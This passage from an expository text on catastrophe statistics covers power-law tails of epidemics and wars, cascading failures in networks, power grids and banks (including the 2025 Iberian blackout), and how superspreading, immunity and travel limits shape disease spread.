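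For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, the average wait is 129 years, or a chance of about 0.8% a year. That counts only the deaths that occurred despite lockdowns and other measures. If COVID-19 would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, as modelling for some countries suggested, the wait for an epidemic of that intensity is 523 years. Over a lifetime of 100 years, the chances are 54% and 17%. Marani and colleagues calculate that the 17% would rise to 44% if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider plausible given environmental change. (The article's summary box gives 38% where the main text gives 17%. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the lower figure is the one that follows from the equation in the text.)

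These estimates for the present combine a recent count of outbreaks with severities from before 1945, when doctors had few vaccines and almost no antibiotics. They therefore apply best to a new disease that medicine cannot yet treat.

### The sizes of wars

In the mid-twentieth century, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tested similar claims on 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, civilians included. For conflicts above 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.50 (α = 0.67), with a standard error of 0.12. If the power law is the right curve, the evidence that ξ is above 1 is therefore much stronger than for epidemics. They also scaled the tolls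 to today's population and applied the same transformation as for epidemics, which raised the mean for conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths from 17.7 million to 36.9 million.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a 2018 analysis of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which counts only battle deaths. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, it reports an exponent of 1.53 for the probability of a given size, which corresponds to α = 0.53 for the probability of exceeding a size. The record fits both of Richardson's claims. If the same pattern continues, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) is 43% over a century.

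| Study | Events | Measure | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths | 0.62 |
| Corral | Same epidemics | Deaths | 0.34 to over 1, rising with the threshold |
| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, 1600 to 1945 | Deaths per year as a share of world population | 0.71 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts, AD 1 to 2015 | Deaths, including civilians | 0.67 |
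| Clauset | 95 wars between states, 1823 to 2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 |

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied how wars escalate. According to the Mershon Center's summary, *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of surpassing every international war of the past two centuries. With 50 wars per century, the chance that at least one kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle is about 13%. Braumoeller argues that wars escalate because leaders do not like to lose, so they take a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time but end in a catastrophe nobody intended.

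*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to examine how wars grow. A war could become large by starting large, lasting long or intensifying. From one year of a war to the next, deaths were about as likely to rise as to fall, with roughly a 10% chance that they would double and a 1% chance that they would grow tenfold or more.

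They then simulated civil wars by drawing a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical data and multiplying the toll by a random historical factor each year. This repeated multiplication over a random period reproduced the actual range of civil war sizes without any fitted parameters. Without the yearly factors, the simulation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to subside. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states, and suggest this is because governments can tax, conscript and bring in allies. Their evidence on wars between states is thinner, because only 18 of these wars lasted more than a year. To match the historical record, they used the escalation factors from civil wars, multiplied the first-year toll by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, applied two factors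 per year. The match shows that escalation could account for the largest wars, but they had adjusted the model to produce it.

### Whether war has declined

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "Long Peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Steven Pinker later cited it in arguing that violence of all kinds has declined. A war with more than 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, compared with every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

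Clauset tested whether the relative peace after 1940 could be luck by running simulations that kept the historical starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, there was a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last about another hundred years from 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from chance. The rate of large wars may still have halved, because the test needs more than 160 years of data to detect such a change, and 64 years provide little evidence either way.

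Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point with waiting times. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have begun 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one are weak evidence that the rate has changed. At a constant rate of one per 93 years, the chance of sixty years without such a conflict is 52%, and at half that rate it is 72%. The gap is therefore 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate, so *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, overstates the case when it says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

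In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that the Correlates of War database hides a real decline in how often wars begin. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore leaves out the American Civil War and lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. They connect the change with the Korean War, from which, in their account, both superpowers learned how dangerous it was to upset the status quo by force.

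Battle deaths are an imperfect measure for either side of this argument. Better military medicine turns deaths into injuries, so modern wars can look milder than they are. Battle deaths can also understate older wars, because they leave out disease and famine, which used to kill far more people. Project Mars counts about 100,000 battle deaths in the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, while estimates of the total run to tens of millions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller defended the Correlates of War data because scholars have been checking and correcting the entries for six decades, which answers the criticism that deaths are miscounted but not that whole wars are missing.

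Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how often wars start with how far they escalate. Braumoeller also found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War ended, but found no fall in how far wars escalate once they have begun. Wars may well have become rarer but no less likely to become very large once they start. The risk of a very large war would then be lower, though not negligible. If half as many wars broke out, Clauset's 43% would drop to about 25%.

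### The limits of a historical tail

A curve fitted to past events can predict future ones only if the two are similar. Corral doubts this for epidemics, because they spread differently in the Middle Ages and met weaker countermeasures. The reach of armies also limited how many people past wars could kill. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the world's population, but a war in ancient Italy could not have affected anyone in Australia. Scaling old death tolls to today's population does not solve this problem, because it assumes that an event would kill the same share of people now as it did then. Scaling the Black Death this way gives 2.7 billion deaths in a world of 7.7 billion.

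A hazard that has never caused a disaster adds no data to the curve. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is not among the 72 epidemics because it had killed only 858 people, fewer than the 1,000 needed for inclusion. The Correlates of War list contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from the 43% estimate about how such a war might go. Even if a kind of disaster has not happened for 80 years, its chance could still be as high as 3.7% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

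The shape of a curve is also weak evidence about causes. Clauset's exponent of 0.53 for wars is close to 1/2, which can come from a branching process at *R* = 1, like an epidemic at its threshold, or from steady growth that stops at a random time. The Mershon Center's article infers from the power law that only chance separates a small war from a very large one. But the sizes would look the same if alliances, weapons and war aims determined how far each war went and varied from war to war. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data from inside the events, such as the yearly death counts that Clauset and colleagues used for wars or records of who infected whom in an epidemic.

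## How failures spread through connected networks

In a real population, power grid or banking system, failures usually spread along links, but a branching process leaves out who is connected to whom. Network theorists study how the pattern of links between the parts, called nodes, affects the size of a cascade. Some failures cross every link. Others spread to a node only after several of its neighbours have failed, pass back and forth between two networks, or push extra load onto the nodes that survive.

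### Failures that cross every link

In a simple model, the nodes of a large network are linked at random, with an average of *c* links per node, and a failed node always brings down its neighbours. One failure then destroys every node connected to it, directly or through other nodes, so the damage depends on how large the connected pieces of the network are.

Let *S* be the share of nodes in the largest piece. A node lies outside this piece only if none of its links lead into it. Each link leads there with probability *S*, so a node has *cS* such links on average, and their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is $e^{-cS}$, so

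$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

Up to *c* = 1, the only solution is *S* = 0, so the network consists of small fragments. Above 1, a large connected piece appears and grows quickly. It contains 18% of nodes at *c* = 1.1, 58% at 1.5, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3. The formula also gives the chance that a branching process takes off, with *c* in place of *R*, because tracing links outwards from a node is a branching process. If a failure crosses each link with probability *T*, then *cT* replaces *c*. A network with two links per node is therefore at the threshold if failures cross half of its links.

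In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, Newman, Strogatz and Watts extended the theory to networks in which some nodes have far more links than others. They compared its predictions with real networks, including the World Wide Web and the directors of large American companies. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but others were not, perhaps because real networks have social structure that random ones lack.

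Connection can also keep a network working, since a power station or an internet router is of little use when cut off from the rest. If nodes have *c* links each on average and random failures leave a fraction *p* of them, the survivors have *pc* links each on average, so a large connected piece remains as long as *p* is above 1/*c*. A network with four links per node can lose almost three-quarters of its nodes before it falls apart. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, note that random failures are even less likely to break up a network with a few very well-connected hubs. In their view, this explains why the internet is so stable and why computer viruses survive on it for so long.

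### Failures that need several failed neighbours

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), Duncan Watts used a different rule, in which a node fails only when a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. He meant the model to cover infrastructure breakdowns and also fads, where a person might take up a fashion only after enough friends have.

Suppose the fraction is one-fifth. A node with five links or fewer fails as soon as one neighbour fails, and Watts called such nodes vulnerable, as *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains. A node with six or more links is stable, because it can survive the loss of one neighbour. Early in a cascade, hardly any node has two failed neighbours, so the cascade has to travel through vulnerable nodes. The average number of vulnerable nodes that each failing one brings down is

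$$R = c \times P(N \le 3)$$

where *N* has a Poisson distribution with mean *c*. The limit is 3 because a vulnerable node has at most five links, and it needs one to receive the failure and another to pass it on. More links raise the first factor, since failures have more routes, but lower the second, since fewer nodes are vulnerable.

| Links per node (*c*) | *R* | Chance that one failure starts a large cascade | Share of nodes that then fail |
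|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.71 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.94 | 87% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 87% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 70% | 99% |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 11% | over 99% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | – |

Large cascades are possible only when *c* is between about 1.02 and 5.8. According to Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, below the lower limit the network splits into disconnected pieces, and above the upper limit most nodes have too many stable neighbours to fail.

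Watts found that cascade sizes follow a power law near the lower limit of this range, so medium-sized cascades give some warning of large ones. Near the upper limit, a cascade either stops almost immediately or spreads to nearly the whole network. At an average of 5.7 links per node, about eight in nine initial failures cause no large cascade.

Above the upper limit, the network is safe only from isolated failures. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough nodes fail at the start. With ten links per node, a single failure does not spread, but if a random 2% of nodes fail at once, nearly all the others follow. A shared defect could cause that many nodes to fail together.

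### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication servers to control them, and the servers need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence in 2010, and Havlin and colleagues review the results. In the model, each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network.

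The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random. This disconnects other nodes in A from the network's largest connected piece, so they fail too. The partners in B of all these failed nodes then fail, which cuts off more nodes in B, whose partners in A fail in turn. Suppose each network has four links per node and 40% of the nodes in A fail at the start. The theory for very large networks gives the following shares of nodes still working, in A at odd-numbered steps and in B at even-numbered ones.

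| Step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | 53% | 43% | 36% | 33% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 11% | 0 |

Losses fall from nine percentage points at the second step to only about one and a half at the eighth, so an operator might think at that point that the cascade was ending. It then speeds up and destroys both networks. Simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes show the same long plateau and sudden drop.

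If 38% of the nodes in A had failed at the start instead of 40%, the cascade would have stopped with 37% of nodes still working. The collapse is abrupt because a node has to be connected in both networks. In a single network, the share *P* of nodes still working at the end satisfies

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-cP})$$

where *p* is the share that survived the initial failure. With two networks, the condition for being connected applies twice:

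$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-cP})^2$$

When *P* is small, halving it roughly halves the right-hand side of the first equation, so a small working core can sustain itself. The same change cuts the right-hand side of the second equation to about a quarter, so a small core always shrinks. The smallest core that can survive has 1.26/*c* of the nodes, or 31% when *c* is 4. The threshold for *p* also rises from 1/*c* to 2.4554/*c*, so with four links per node, the coupled networks can survive losing only 39% of A's nodes, compared with 75% for a single network.

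Collapse becomes gradual again if enough nodes can work without a partner, as a server with its own emergency power supply can. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*, calculated how many are enough in a closely related model, where pairs of nodes in one network depend on each other. If a share *q* of nodes have such a partner, collapse is abrupt when *q* is above

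$$q_c = \frac{c + 1 - \sqrt{2c+1}}{c}$$

When *c* = 4, a network in which no node depends on a partner can lose 75% of its nodes before it falls apart. The figure drops to 67% if a quarter of nodes have partners, 50% if half do and 22% if all do. The connected part shrinks smoothly to nothing only if no more than half the nodes have partners, because the independent nodes then have enough links among themselves to hold a small core together. Dependence also makes hubs a weakness, since a hub can fail when a poorly connected partner does.

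Havlin and colleagues illustrate the theory with Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003. They attribute it to the coupling of the power and communication networks, but their map of the cascade is a simulation rather than a record of events. They produced it by running the model on Italian data, with each server assigned to the nearest power station. In their inquiry, the European grid operators described a different start, in which a Swiss power line failed after electricity arced to a tree and another line then overloaded.

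Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, looked for dependence between much broader systems. They took 50 global risks from a World Economic Forum report, along with experts' opinions about which ones influence each other. They then used news and other sources to identify the months from 2000 to 2012 when each risk was active. A model in which active risks could trigger connected ones matched this record better than a model without links. This is only weak evidence that one risk caused another, because two risks can be active at the same time for a shared reason, and the experts gave their opinions after most of those years had passed.

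### Load that moves to the surviving parts

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried moves to other lines, some of which may be far away. Suppose ten identical lines share a load equally, each at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 94%. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so they fail as well. Grid operators usually plan for the loss of any one major component, which protects against the first case but not necessarily the second.

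The lines need not be identical for the collapse to be sudden. Suppose their capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the load is *L* per line at the start. If a share *s* of lines survive, each carries *L*/*s*, and the share of lines with enough capacity for that is 1 − *L*/*s*. Setting this equal to *s* gives

$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4L}}{2}$$

At a load of 0.24, 60% of lines survive, and at 0.25, half do. At any higher load, the equation has no solution and every line fails. The breaking point therefore depends on how much spare capacity the surviving lines have, and rising demand can push a grid past it even if the grid's connections don't change.

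### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed just after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators carried out the official investigation, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

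*Foire aux questions* (2026), by the French grid operator RTE, compares voltage to the pressure in a water pipe. Operators control voltage through reactive power, the part of the current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb less of it when they carry less electricity, so a lightly loaded grid tends to have high voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that cut its output or disconnected did less to hold the voltage down.

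Two episodes of oscillation had disturbed the European grid in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped them by reducing exports from Spain to France and switching on extra lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. The voltage was still within the permitted range at 12:32.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW in the following minute, and small ones begin to disconnect. |
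| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | Protection devices cut the alternating-current lines to France. |
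| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the blackout is complete. |

The disconnections near Granada and Badajoz were 19 seconds apart, but the next group of plants began to disconnect only one second later. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. As in load shifting, the remaining equipment had to take over the work of the equipment that was lost. Here, though, that work was voltage control, and lines contributed to the problem by carrying too little power rather than too much.

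The safety margin was also very small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. France normally limits the voltage to 420. Some Spanish plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that when the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was only 417.9 kilovolts.

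Spain also had unused shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had switched some off a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations caused low voltages, and had to switch them back on by hand. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

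Automatic systems disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, as designed, but this could not stop a voltage cascade. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The same kind of protection had worked in July 2021, when a fault in France cut Spain off from the rest of Europe. *Electricity supply restored in those areas of Spain* (2021), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, puts the sudden loss of imports at 2,500 MW. Spain lost about the same amount of power in the 78 seconds before 12:33:18 in 2025, so the size of the initial loss does not explain why the 2021 incident caused local power cuts and the 2025 incident caused a total blackout.

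### What stopped the blackout at the border

As Spanish plants disconnected, the flow on the alternating-current lines between France and Spain automatically turned towards Spain and supported its grid. Once the two grids lost synchronism, those lines could have spread the disturbance north, but protection devices detected the problem and cut them. RTE compares this to a drawbridge. It has an interest in praising its own defences, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) confirms that the rest of Europe suffered no significant disturbance. In south-western France, a reactor at the Golfech nuclear plant shut down and some customers lost power for less than 20 minutes.

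The direct-current link behaved differently because operators had set it to carry a fixed amount of power, so it kept sending electricity from Spain to France until the final collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that this setting, which helps to damp oscillations, did not reduce the support Spain received from Europe.

The connections to France and Morocco then helped end the blackout. French operators re-energized a line into Spain by 12:44, and the Moroccan connection followed at 13:04, according to the chronology in ENTSO-E (2025). France supplied 500 MW at first and 2,000 MW by the evening. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored around 4:00 the next morning. Permanent isolation would also have protected France from the blackout, but it would have deprived Spain of this help.

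### When connection protects

Banks also share risks through their connections. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and those whose losses exceed their capital fail too. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense connections make a banking system safer under small shocks but can make it more fragile under large ones.

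A simplified example has 20 banks with 5 units of capital each. One fails and defaults on some of its debts. In a ring, each bank has borrowed from just one other, so a lender that fails as a result passes any loss its capital cannot cover to its own lender. In a fully connected system, every bank has borrowed equally from all the others. In a third arrangement, the banks form two separate groups of ten, and each bank has borrowed equally from all the others in its group.

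| Unpaid debt | Further failures in a ring | Further failures with full connection | Further failures with two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 | 19 | 19 | 9 |

Full connection works best for losses of up to 95 units, the combined capital of the other 19 banks. If the loss is larger, they all fail together, whereas separation saves half of the system. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how large the shocks will be to choose the safest arrangement.

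Real loans also differ in size. A bank that has spread its lending over ten borrowers may survive a default that would ruin a bank with only one. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) therefore adapts the threshold model to links of different strengths. Neither model covers every way banks fail. Depositors may withdraw their money from a healthy bank because they fear it will fail, and banks with no loans to each other may fail together because they own the same assets, which are falling in value.

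In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht found that a moderate number of links between two networks best limits large cascades. They modelled load as grains of sand falling on the networks' nodes. A node with too many grains topples and sends them to its neighbours, which may then topple too. Adding a few links reduced the largest cascades in each network, because each could pass excess load to the other. With too many links, large cascades crossed over more often, and the capacity added by the links let more load build up before nodes toppled. The best number of links also differed between networks with different capacities, so the owners of two connected grids might disagree about how closely to connect them.

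In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues challenged the result about interdependent networks by comparing the abstract model with more detailed simulations of a power grid and its communication system. Connecting the two networks more closely always made the system more fragile in the abstract model, but made it more robust in all but the most extreme of the detailed simulations, because operators could use the communication network to control the grid during a cascade.

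Their result is more relevant to real power grids, since it accounts for both the physics of electricity and the purpose of the communication links. But it holds only if the communication system mostly survives the power failure. In the Iberian blackout, the main grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some local distributors and power plants failed, which slowed the recovery. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without the public network.

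## Infectious disease as a multiplying harm

Diseases also spread through a network of people and their contacts, and the reproduction number *R* depends on those contacts. Suppose an infected person meets ten others a day, has a 5% chance of infecting each, and stays infectious for five days. If nobody they meet is immune, that person infects 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 others on average, so *R* is 2.5. Staying at home reduces the number of contacts, masks reduce the chance of infection at each contact, and isolating the sick early shortens the time in which they can infect others.

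COVID-19 began with an *R* close to this. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and worldwide travel to the cases that travellers carried out of China. They estimated that *R* was 2.57 and that infections doubled every 4.2 days. At that pace, one case becomes a million in twelve weeks. Their model begins with 40 infections in late November 2019 and reaches about 118,000 in Wuhan by 22 January 2020, with a range of 62,000 to 200,000. They estimated that the authorities in mainland China detected about one infection in four.

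### When immunity stops the growth

Since new infections in the SIR model start to fall once the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/*R*, an epidemic shrinks when the share of immune people exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

For *R* = 2.5 this is 60%. For an *R* of 15, a common figure for measles, it is 93%.

Infections continue past the herd immunity threshold. With *R* = 2.5 and no countermeasures, the threshold is 60% of the population, but the epidemic eventually reaches 89%. In a country of 10 million, that is 2.9 million infections beyond the threshold. A fully effective vaccine given to 60% of people beforehand would prevent nearly all of the 8.9 million infections.

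Cutting contacts by 60% also brings *R* down from 2.5 to 1, but only for as long as people maintain the reduction. Those who avoided infection are still susceptible, so cases start growing again when contacts return to normal. The delay helps mainly if a vaccine or a better treatment arrives before then.

The formula assumes that everyone mixes equally, but people with many contacts tend to catch a disease early. Their immunity then blocks more transmission than other people's does, so the threshold can be lower. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* points out that this lowers the threshold only if the people who spread the disease most are also the most likely to catch it. If some people are more infectious for biological reasons, an epidemic does not infect them earlier than others. Fading immunity and new variants reduce a population's protection, so COVID-19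 kept returning to populations that had already had large waves.

### Superspreading

Two diseases with the same *R* can behave very differently if one spreads evenly and the other mostly through a few people. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues modeled the number of people each case infects as a negative binomial distribution with mean *R* and variance *R*(1 + *R*/*k*), where *k* is the dispersion parameter. A small *k* means very uneven transmission, while a very large *k* gives the Poisson distribution of the simple branching process. They estimated *k* at about 0.16 for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003.

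*Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) compared the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries early in the pandemic. Some countries had imported cases but little local spread, which would be surprising if every case infected two or three others. Assuming an average of 2.5 new infections per case (*R* = 2.5), the best fit was a dispersion parameter *k* of about 0.1, which means that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of the spread. A review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found significantly uneven transmission in 21 of 26 studies, but estimates of the share of people responsible for 80% of infections ranged from 1% to 38%.

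Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a country where nobody is immune and *R* is 2.5. With a negative binomial distribution, the chance *q* that the chain of infections dies out satisfies

$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

The following table compares *k* = 0.1 with even (Poisson) transmission.

| | Even transmission | Strong superspreading (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the traveller infects nobody | 8% | 72% |
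| Chance that the chain dies out | 11% | 86% |
| Average new cases in the fifth generation, all chains | 98 | 98 |
| Average new cases in the fifth generation, surviving chains only | 109 | 680 |

The overall average is the same in both columns, but superspreading concentrates the cases in fewer chains. A chain usually survives because someone infected a large number of people early on. After that, it grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, like any other chain.

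A country can therefore escape several introductions by luck. With *k* = 0.1, there is a 47% chance that five separate introductions all die out, even if the country does nothing to stop them. With twenty introductions, the chance that at least one takes off is 95%. Health officials who have seen a few introductions die out have learned little about how well their defences work.

The number of people each case infects may have an even fatter tail than the negative binomial allows. Under that distribution, the chance of a very large superspreading event falls exponentially with its size. In *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, Wong and Collins (2020) collected 60 events in which one person infected more than six others, 45 from COVID-19 and 15 from SARS. The largest, in Hong Kong, involved 187 infections. The tail resembled a power law with α between 1 and 2, which would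 mean a finite mean but an infinite variance. The estimated variance remained infinite when they changed each count by up to 50% or removed up to ten events at random.

*Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* argues that this result depends on pooling two diseases, since the two largest events were both SARS. Wong and Collins also analysed contact-tracing data from South Korea, and their estimates of the tail parameter ξ across the additional datasets ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8. The variance is finite when ξ is below 0.5, so the evidence for uneven spread of COVID-19 is much stronger than the evidence for an infinite variance.

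When spread is uneven, health officials can prevent much of the transmission by preventing a few large events. Wong and Collins simulated two networks of 1,000 people with an average of ten links each. In the network where a few people had very many links, isolating everyone with more than ten links, about a fifth of the population, brought *R* below 1. In the more even network, the same rule isolated about half the population and still did not bring *R* below 1. Governments rarely know who has the most contacts, but they can limit large gatherings without that information.

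### From one city to the world

Before modern transport, epidemics such as the Black Death moved across Europe roughly as a wave. Air travel broke this pattern, since a disease can reach another continent before it reaches the next province. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, recovered the wave by changing the definition of distance. If a share $P_{mn}$ of the travellers leaving place *n* go to place *m*, the effective distance from *n* to *m* is

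$$d_{mn} = 1 - \ln P_{mn}$$

Probabilities multiply along a route, so taking their logarithms allows the distances to be added. Suppose an airport sends 1% of its passengers directly to a distant city and 50% to a hub, which sends 10% of its passengers on to that city. The direct route has an effective length of 5.6 and the route through the hub 5.0, so the disease is more likely to arrive through the hub.

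Brockmann and Helbing simulated an epidemic starting in Hong Kong and spreading between 4,069 airports, with an SIR model running at each. Effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times, compared with 34% for distance in kilometres. Real outbreaks are a better test, because in the simulation the same flight network generated both the epidemic and the effective distances. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, distance in kilometres explained only 4% of the variation in when the disease reached different countries. Effective distance had a clear linear relationship with arrival times, though with more scatter than in the simulation. SARS showed the same pattern in 2003.

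The method also predicts relative arrival times before anyone knows how contagious a disease is. A place at twice the effective distance should have its first case after about twice as long. A higher *R* speeds up the whole wave but leaves the order of arrival unchanged.

Reducing travel delays a disease less than one might expect. Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, calculate that cutting travel by a share *f* delays its arrival by about

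$$-\frac{\ln(1-f)}{b}$$

where *b* is the daily growth rate of infections at the source. If half as many people travel, the disease arrives when twice as many of them are infected, which takes one doubling time. For COVID-19 in early 2020, this formula gives a delay of about 4 days for a 50% cut, 14 days for a 90% cut and 28 days for a 99% cut.

Clemens and Ginn examined the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. In places with half as much international travel before the pandemic, the disease arrived one or two weeks later, but final deaths were not detectably lower. Because the study compared places with more or less travel in ordinary times, it provides evidence against permanent limits on travel but does not measure the effect of an emergency border closure.

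### What travel limits achieved in early 2020

China stopped travel from Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that this delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already reached several other cities. The ban had a larger effect abroad, at first reducing the cases other countries imported from mainland China by 77%. Before the ban, about 86% of exported cases had come from Wuhan. Within two or three weeks, exported cases were rising again, now from cities such as Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

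They also simulated limits on all international travel to and from mainland China, with and without measures to reduce transmission inside the country. The table gives the number of imported cases that other countries would detect per day by 1 March.

| | Travel cut by 40% | Travel cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission in China unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Transmission in China cut by 25% | 26 | 5 |

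A modest reduction in transmission combined with a modest travel limit worked better than an almost complete travel ban alone. Lower transmission slows growth every day, while a travel limit removes a fixed share of a growing number of cases.

Even in the most favourable scenario, which halved transmission in China, the model produced about 101 importations to other countries by 1 February. If each importation was a single infected person, with *R* = 2.5 and *k* = 0.1, about 87 of the transmission chains would die out and 14 would keep growing. Large outbreaks appeared in Italy, South Korea and Iran later that month.

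Border controls achieved more where governments also stopped transmission at home. *Should international borders re-open?* estimates that Australia's travel bans cut imported cases by about 88% between January and June 2020. Australia also used quarantine and local lockdowns, and most of its adults were vaccinated before the virus became widespread, so the delay saved lives. The influenza comparisons could not show this benefit because vaccines did not exist or came too late for most people in those pandemics.

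### Overloaded hospitals

A growing outbreak can also make each case deadlier. If admissions double every 4.2 days, an intensive care unit that is half full will be full within a week. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk in intensive care patients with COVID-19* notes that almost a third of English hospitals filled all their ventilator beds in the first wave, including those they had added for the emergency.

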